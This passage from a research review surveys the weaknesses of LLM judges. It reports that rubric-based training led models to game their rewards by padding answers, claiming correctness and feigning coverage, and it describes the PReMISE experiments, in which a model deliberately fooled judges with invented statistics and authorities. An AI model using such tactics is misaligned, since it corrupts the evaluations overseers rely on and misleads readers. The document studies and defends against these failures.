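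|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rating for factual correctness could have fallen without a larger share of the claims being false, because the scale counts errors. One or two incorrect claims earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and at the same error rate per claim, a longer answer will contain more errors. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found that as answers met more of the criteria that call for particular content, they contained more false claims (r = 0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (r = −0.01). Training therefore seems to have added claims without making each one less reliable, though the extra errors still matter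 to a reader who relies on the whole answer.

The rubrics may explain this result. Mahmoud and colleagues had an LLM sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that give credit for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. The largest group, with 49.4%, requires a specific statement, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. These criteria reward accuracy on the points they name. But only 3.6% of the weight was for checking that the whole answer was correct, so a writer could add other claims with little risk of lowering the score.

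During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria they met about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The study didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem, so it shows only a correlation between the rubrics and the decline.

Training with a better judge reduced the loss in quality. In a separate comparison of all four runs, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

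To see what the training was exploiting, Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied a required point, or made a related claim instead. These mistakes fit the idea that judges reward apparent coverage.

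Ordinary tests of the two judges gave little sign of such a large difference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' pass-or-fail verdicts with those of science experts, on a 0-to-100 scale that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-4o mini scored 74.5 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.1. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so they were not clearly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. When they rejected a criterion that the training judge had passed, the training judge was not always wrong. The panel LLMs, not human experts, also rated factual correctness.

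Training helped at first, even with the weaker judge. On HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria, the medical model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 0.316 at step 450. GPT-4o mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

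Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They showed the writer model the rubric and had it answer, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

### Other failures in training

The conflict between coverage and quality is sharper in clinical consultation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised coverage by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting value. The loss appeared only on criteria that the training reward had left out. When two LLM judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in nearly all. A judge from the same model family as the training judge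 measured a smaller loss, so testing with a related judge can understate the damage.

Training can also produce answers that earn rubric credit because they include a claim to be correct, as some did in *OPD Before RL* (2026). Scores fell when the researchers told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text from the answer for each content criterion. Requiring quotations confirms that the answer contains the relevant statements, but doesn't check whether they are true.

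The same study shows how a rubric can stop being informative. At one stage of training, for 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers received full marks. The model learns from differences in score between answers to the same question, so when every answer gets a perfect score, it can't learn from the rubric which ones are more accurate.

### Rubrics that reward invented authorities

In *PReMISE*, a May 2026 study from Amazon, Roy, Pujari and colleagues measured how easily an answer can score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. One of their criteria requires an answer to base its claims on reported evidence or established mechanisms, but an answer can appear to meet it by citing studies or experts that don't exist. Roy and colleagues argue that concrete criteria like this one are easier to exploit than vague ones because they describe exactly what a good answer should look like.

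For each rubric criterion, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote 500 answers meant to deceive, using several methods such as inventing statistics and authorities. DeepSeek-V3 scored them out of 10, and Mistral Large 3 checked whether the high-scoring ones were deceptive. With rubrics derived from human preference data, 46.4% of the answers scored at least 7 and were judged deceptive by Mistral. Rewriting the criteria, for example to list things that should earn no credit, cut this to 36.0% and hardly changed agreement between judges (alpha was 0.53 before and 0.52 after). Rewriting the criteria without regard to agreement cut the rate to 29.9% but lowered alpha to 0.49.

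Deceptive attempts could succeed against a rubric even when agreement between judges was high. For one set of rubrics from earlier research, agreement between judges had an alpha of 0.56, and 51.7% of the deceptive attempts succeeded.

The success rates combine all kinds of deception, so they don't show how often invented authorities work. They may also be too low or too high. Mistral's instructions allowed it to accept sources that were "real or plausible", so it may have missed convincing inventions. But in a sample of 42 answers, at least two of the three human annotators disagreed with Mistral on 6 of the 22 answers it had labelled deceptive.

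The rewritten rubrics are also not designed to verify facts, since Roy and colleagues count a criterion as well formed only if a judge can apply it without fact-checking. Such a criterion can lead a judge to distrust a list of paper titles with no discussion of their contents, but it can't establish whether the papers exist. The researchers didn't train a writing model on any of the rubrics. But training also favours whatever scores well, so a trained model could come to exploit the same weaknesses without anyone intending to deceive the judge.

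### Rewards that also check facts

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) added precision to the usual rubric reward, which measures recall, or how much of the rubric an answer covers. Precision requires each part of the answer to be both necessary and factually correct. The rubric helps determine what is necessary, and a separate grader checks the facts.

Suppose a rubric lists ten points. A short answer makes ten statements, eight of which each correctly cover a different point, so its recall and precision are both 0.8. A longer answer adds 20 statements to these, but only one of them correctly covers another point. Its recall is 0.9, but its precision is only 9/30, or 0.3. The longer answer would earn a higher reward if the reward were based on recall alone, but a lower one if it were the average of recall and precision (0.6 against 0.8).

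The model trained with the usual reward beat the untrained model in only 10.6% of comparisons on medical questions and 22.1% on HealthBench. Adding precision to the reward raised these figures to 68.0% and 74.1%. The answers were also shorter but covered about as much of the rubric.

This is good evidence that the design of the reward can prevent much of the damage. It doesn't show how much more accurate the answers became, because the comparisons measured overall quality and the precision score combines whether claims are correct with whether they are necessary. Some of the gain may have come from removing unnecessary text. If the grader that checks the facts usually accepts claims it can't verify, training can still reward invented details that are relevant to the question.

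## How can LLM grading of factual analysis be made more accurate?

LLM judges grade factual analysis more accurately when they receive information they lack, such as an expert's notes on the question or the sources behind a report's claims. Elaborate prompts help much less and sometimes make grading worse. A statistical correction can turn a judge's pass rate into a better estimate of how many reports are good, but it fails when one system's errors are harder to spot than another's. Judges can also be retrained, though the training pairs written for OffsetBias made little difference to concreteness bias. Most studies of these remedies measured agreement with experts or with correct answers, which is only indirect evidence that a judge has stopped crediting false details.

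### Expert guidance for each question

In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much an expert's notes help an LLM judge. In their benchmark, AI systems write reports on 50 expert-level topics in 13 fields. For each topic, a specialist listed what an adequate report should contain, as statements a judge can check against the text, and a second specialist reviewed the list.

The researchers collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports and compared them with the scores of five LLM judges. They first told the judges only to assess overall quality. They then added to the instructions a set of broad qualities such as analytical soundness, then 101 detailed rubric items that are the same for every report, and finally the expert's notes on the topic. The table gives averages over the five judges.

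| What the judge received (2026 study) | Pearson's r with experts | Spearman's ρ with experts | Pairs in the experts' order | Alpha between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for overall quality | 0.63 | 0.59 | 68% | 0.46 |
| + broad qualities | 0.66 | 0.62 | 77% | 0.32 |
| + 101 rubric items | 0.64 | 0.59 | 76% | 0.33 |
| + expert's notes on the topic | 0.73 | 0.71 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.74 | 79% | – |

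The 101 general items did not improve on the broad qualities, but the notes on the topic improved every measure. The notes also reduced the variation among judges, with the standard deviation of their Pearson correlations with the experts falling from 0.12 to 0.06. With only 45 reports, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.84. Every step used the same reports, so the gain is probably more certain than that range suggests.

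This method requires two specialists for every question, so it suits teams that grade many reports per question better than teams that grade only one. Like any rubric, the notes also don't help a judge catch an invented figure on a point they don't mention.

A cheaper alternative is to have the judge write the notes. In MERG, a method from Song and colleagues, the judge first writes background notes on the subject and lists its possible biases, then creates a rubric and scores the text. The judges were Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

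MERG lowered the average correlation between the judges' ratings from 0.64 to 0.43 on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on texts by Qwen3-235B. Agreement rose by 0.22 for educational writing and 0.27 for academic writing, but fell by 0.06 for literature. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges had previously agreed on surface qualities and that MERG made them evaluate the texts in more depth.

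In one example, a pitch to investors described a tutoring company in China, where a 2021 policy had banned that kind of business. With an ordinary rubric, Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. With MERG, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 because of the regulations and faulty projections, and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

A simpler explanation for the overall fall in agreement may be that each judge wrote its own rubric. In a separate test on DeepSeek-R1's texts, the scores of judges with independent rubrics correlated at 0.22. Giving the judges the same five headings, with no further content, raised this to 0.54. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether MERG made the scores more accurate.

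### Prompts, rubrics and choice of judge

A good rubric in a single prompt often works as well as a more complicated procedure. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods:

- The single-rubric method puts the task, the rubric and the scoring scale into one prompt.
- Metaprompting has an LLM rewrite the rubric in more detail before grading.
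- The list-of-items method checks each required element in a separate call and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has an LLM split the rubric into smaller criteria with different weights.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to revise the prompt until it makes fewer errors on artificial examples.

The researchers tried these methods on four sets of expert-graded texts: 235 student essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 replies to harmful requests. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', as a percentage of the scoring scale. "Separate criteria" means the list-of-items method for the biology answers and DNA orders, and criteria decomposition for the essays and replies to harmful requests.

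| Texts (GPT-4.1, 2026 study) | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Separate criteria | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on all four. Some of the gaps on essays and biology are too small to matter, but on harmful requests two of the complicated methods more than quadrupled the error. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation failed because the artificial examples differed from the real texts.

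The headline result, that the single-rubric method cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing these judges with two weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and the grading model Prometheus. Those models also used a single rubric, so the reduction shows the value of a better judge. The evidence for a simpler method is in the table above.

Checking items separately helped some weaker models. On the biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, but on the DNA orders, it increased the error of all five models. Dev and colleagues tested only older models without extended reasoning, so current judges may handle complicated procedures better. None of the texts were long research reports.

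According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google advises using a separate evaluator for each quality, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished formatting doesn't raise the accuracy score. The RAND results don't contradict this advice because they concern the error in a text's total score. Separate scores could still show a team which quality a judge is rewarding.

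Prompt wording can also change the kind of mistakes a judge makes without changing how many. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult questions as right or wrong, with the verified correct answers in view.

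The judge designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, but their own verdicts partly determined what counted as correct. When at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on a question, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. All 60 agreed on 429 questions, so every design was counted as correct on those. The average of 21 errors per design therefore came entirely from the other 171 questions, where average accuracy was about 88%.

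The length of the prompt hardly affected the judges' accuracy, but it changed the type of errors they made. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of their errors were accepting wrong answers, compared with 52.4% with the longest. The choice of model affected the type of error even more. On the 124 questions where the designs nearly all agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. Gemini may have favoured answers from a related model. Lower reasoning effort made no meaningful difference.

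A team that wants to stop false claims from passing should check the true negative rate as well as overall accuracy. Averaging scores from several judges can also help. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences, averaging three different models brought the scores 35–37% closer to human averages. Those tasks are much simpler than grading a report, and averaging can't remove a mistake that all three models share.

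### Checking claims one by one

Claim checking compares a report's statements with evidence, so a false figure doesn't earn credit just for looking precise. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the factual claims from the report.
2. Retrieve the evidence for each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts, giving more weight to claims on which the conclusion depends.

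Han and colleagues built a checker for DEER that shows how the first three steps work. Many sentences in a report rely on a source cited earlier. For example, a report might cite a source for the claim that some solar cells exceed 45% efficiency, then say in the next sentence, without a citation, that layered materials made this possible. The checker traces the second sentence back to the first and looks for support in the same source.

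With the settings the researchers chose, the claims GPT-5 mini extracted covered 90.7% of those that experts had marked. Its verdicts on whether the evidence supported a claim had an F1 score of 87.3% (F1 is high only if a checker finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms). Giving it whole documents instead of selected passages raised the F1 score to 91.6%, but also increased the cost of checking 1,000 claims from $0.95 to $3.46.

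Checking claims can reveal differences that an ordinary quality score misses. When GPT-5.2 wrote reports for DEER, its analytical soundness scores were similar with web search (6.05) and without it (6.21), but its information integrity score was 5.57 with search and 2.11 without. Some of that gap is probably due to missing sources, since the checker can't confirm a claim that has no source.

One weakness of this design is that it doesn't test claims with no source. If the solar report adds that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane and cites nothing for it anywhere, the checker classifies the claim as unverifiable. A team should therefore count unsourced claims separately or search for evidence beyond the report's own citations.

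Claims need to be weighted by importance because reports contain many minor facts, which can raise the score even when a major claim is wrong. Suppose a report makes nine correct background claims and one false claim on which its recommendation depends. Counting all ten equally gives a score of 90%. If the false claim has a weight of 6 and the others have a weight of 1, the score is 9/15, or 60%. An expert has to choose the weights, or at least check them, because a judge that can't tell which claim is decisive will assign them badly.

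Even a perfect check of every citation would miss a bad inference from true facts. For example, a report might attribute a fall in reading scores to library closures that happened years after the fall began. The citations for the closures and the fall would both pass. To find the error, the judge has to treat "the closures caused the fall" as a separate claim and identify what evidence would support it. A false claim can also pass a citation check if its source is wrong or out of date.

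Claim checking also can't penalise a report for what it leaves out. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage. It uses Wikipedia to map the topics around a subject and the links between them, then turns each link into a rubric item. The benchmark has 144 research questions and 44,102 items, or about 306 per question. The AI systems being tested are given only the question.

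The map lets Huang and colleagues separate breadth, which is how many main directions a report covers, from depth, which is how far it follows connected facts within them. The overall score for each question is

coverage = √(breadth × depth)

so a report can't make up fully for poor breadth with great depth. Perplexity's research tool and Grok 4.5 had nearly the same average depth (54.1% and 53.7%), but Grok had more breadth (49.1% against 40.0%). Counting satisfied items in one total could hide that difference. The best system, Claude Opus 5, had an overall score of 57.0%.

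The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed closely with people on individual items (macro-F1 of 0.893, an average over the possible verdicts), but judging items is a much narrower task than judging the quality of a report. The coverage score also doesn't penalise false claims elsewhere in the text, so it needs to be combined with an accuracy check. On its own, it would reward the apparent coverage that judges may already favour.

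### When the judge's evidence is incomplete or conflicts with its beliefs

Extra information can make a judge less accurate if the information has gaps. In the November 2026 study *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, judges checked whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer standard, and in some conditions also a line from a record of which standards had replaced others.

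With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 answers that cited a replaced standard. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so 24 of the outdated standards looked current. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge (November 2026 study) | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
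|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. They usually failed to flag the outdated citation, although they had caught many of the same errors from the texts alone. The true line "no replacement recorded" hurt their performance nearly as much as the false line "in force".

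With a warning, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had missed with the incomplete record, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly said that 8 of 48 current standards had been replaced when it had no record, none when it had the incomplete record, and 8 again when it was also given the warning. The warning therefore seems to have made judges rely on the texts again rather than use the record more carefully. The study covers one type of error in one collection of documents, but claim checkers often depend on databases with similar gaps. A team could run the judge with and without the record and have a person review the disagreements.

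Judges can also ignore the reference answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, taken from other questions in the same set of science questions, and told judges to grade only by the reference. In the table, a verdict counts as accurate if it follows the reference, whether or not the reference is true.

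| Judge (January 2026 study) | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement reference agreed with what the judge had already learned, so the judges could follow the instructions but often relied on their own knowledge instead. Step-by-step reasoning prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

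A judge that rejects false references could protect a team from mistakes in its own answer key, but it may also reject a correct reference when its knowledge is out of date, as with a recently amended law. In *No Free Labels*, by contrast, deliberately wrong references made judges much worse at grading difficult questions. Judges may follow references on unfamiliar subjects, where they risk accepting wrong ones, and resist them on familiar subjects, where they risk rejecting correct ones. GPT-5 largely avoided the problem, losing no more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, so newer reasoning models may be much less affected.

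### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If a team knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true share of good reports from the share that the judge passes. The judge passes good reports at its true positive rate, and it passes bad ones whenever it fails to reject them:

observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + (1 − true negative rate) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

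true rate = (observed rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's reports, with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.50. The true rate is then

(0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

The judge's raw figure was 13 percentage points too high because it accepted half of the bad reports.

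Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, took this formula from a 1978 method for medical screening tests and added confidence intervals. They estimate the judge's two rates from a sample that people have also graded. When GPT-4.1 mini judged chatbot comparisons, the correction brought the estimated win rates of all six systems closer to the human result. The 95% confidence intervals contained the human result 95–99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

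Intervals are wide because the formula divides by a number below 1, which magnifies any error in the rates. If the team in the example estimates its judge's rates from 100 good and 100 bad reports, the margin of error on the 0.67 is about 0.10, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of reports. If experts graded 200 of the system's reports instead, the margin would be about 0.07, and the team wouldn't need the judge.

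The correction beats human grading alone only when the judge is accurate enough. If its true positive and true negative rates are equal, both must be above about 0.85, or higher if most reports are good or most are bad. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

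The formula also assumes that the judge treats all good reports alike and all bad reports alike. A concreteness bias breaks that assumption. Imagine a second system whose reports are good exactly as often as the first system's, 67% of the time, but whose errors contain more specific details. If the judge rejects only 20% of its bad reports, it passes

0.95 × 0.67 + 0.80 × 0.33 ≈ 0.90

of the system's reports. Applying the first system's rates to this figure gives (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.45, or about 0.89. The two systems are equally good, but the correction has widened the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 22.

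In an experiment in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two models answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33.0 points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

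Estimating separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the experts' grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average on the sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the experts' grades. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too large. The method also needs expert grades for each system a team wants to compare.

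Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's true positive and true negative rates for each system, with confidence intervals. A clear difference in these rates between systems is a warning against using shared rates, but shared rates can mislead even when there is no clear difference. On maths questions, the judge's rates for the two models didn't differ significantly, yet correcting with shared rates still produced a clear gap between models that were practically tied.

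Lee and colleagues suggest a partial solution for judges whose ratings are affected by features such as length. They group the texts by that feature, estimate the judge's error rates in each group, use those rates to correct the group's result, and average the corrected results. Evaluators could group reports by amount of detail in the same way, but they would need enough expert-graded good and bad reports in every group. The correction would still fail if errors were harder to spot in one system's detailed reports than in another's.

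### A protocol for grading analytical reports

The steps below combine the remedies for a team that has some access to experts. "Tested" means that researchers have measured the step's effect on grading, though not always on long reports. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. At least two experts rate a sample of reports without seeing each other's ratings, the judge's scores or the names of the systems. | Recommendation, following common research practice |
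| 2. Give the judge an expert's notes on each question, and a reference answer or sources where they exist. | Tested |
| 3. Check individual claims against sources, count unsourced claims, and warn the judge about gaps in any record. | Partly tested. Counting unsourced claims is a recommendation. |
| 4. Score accuracy and presentation separately. | Recommendation |
| 5. Test the judge on paired texts that differ only in whether a detail is true. | Recommendation, based on similar research tests |
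| 6. Combine two or three judges from different developers. | Tested on ratings of single sentences |
| 7. Report the judge's agreement with experts beside the experts' agreement with each other, and give its error rates for each system. | Recommendation |

The expert-graded sample needs enough bad reports to estimate the judge's true negative rate, which is the share of bad reports it rejects. If the judge rejects five of ten bad reports, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.24 to 0.76. If it rejects fifty of a hundred, the interval is about 0.40 to 0.60. A team whose systems rarely fail can search for bad reports to add to the sample, but it then needs a random sample to estimate the share of good reports.

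For the paired texts, an expert changes one correct detail in a sentence, keeping the length and the rest of the wording the same. "The city closed 14 of its 52 libraries" could become "The city closed 23 of its 52 libraries". If a judge compares 50 such pairs, shown in random order, it should choose the true version at least 33 times before the team concludes that it does better than chance. The judge should have the same sources as in ordinary grading, because the team is testing whether its real procedure catches false details.

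Grading a third version with no exact details shows how much credit the details earn. Suppose a judge gives an average of 6.0 to the vague versions, 7.5 to those with true details and 7.4 to those with false ones. True details add 1.5 points and false ones 1.4, so false details earn 93% as much credit as true ones. Ideally, the false versions would score below the vague ones. A judge can show this bias even if it agrees well with experts on ordinary reports, where false details may be rare.

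Scoring accuracy and presentation separately keeps good writing from hiding false claims. The accuracy score should depend on the claim checks and on whether the report's inferences are sound, and the presentation score on its structure and clarity. If the team needs a single ranking, it can set a minimum accuracy score and compare presentation only among the reports that pass.

The final results should show how closely the LLM judge agrees with experts, and how closely experts agree with each other, so that readers can decide how far to trust the judge's scores. For example, a team might state that on 120 reports, the judge's accuracy scores correlated with a single expert's at 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.58), and two experts' scores correlated at 0.50 (0.35 to 0.62). The team should also give the judge model and date, and repeat the expert comparison whenever the judge, the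 prompt or the systems being graded change.
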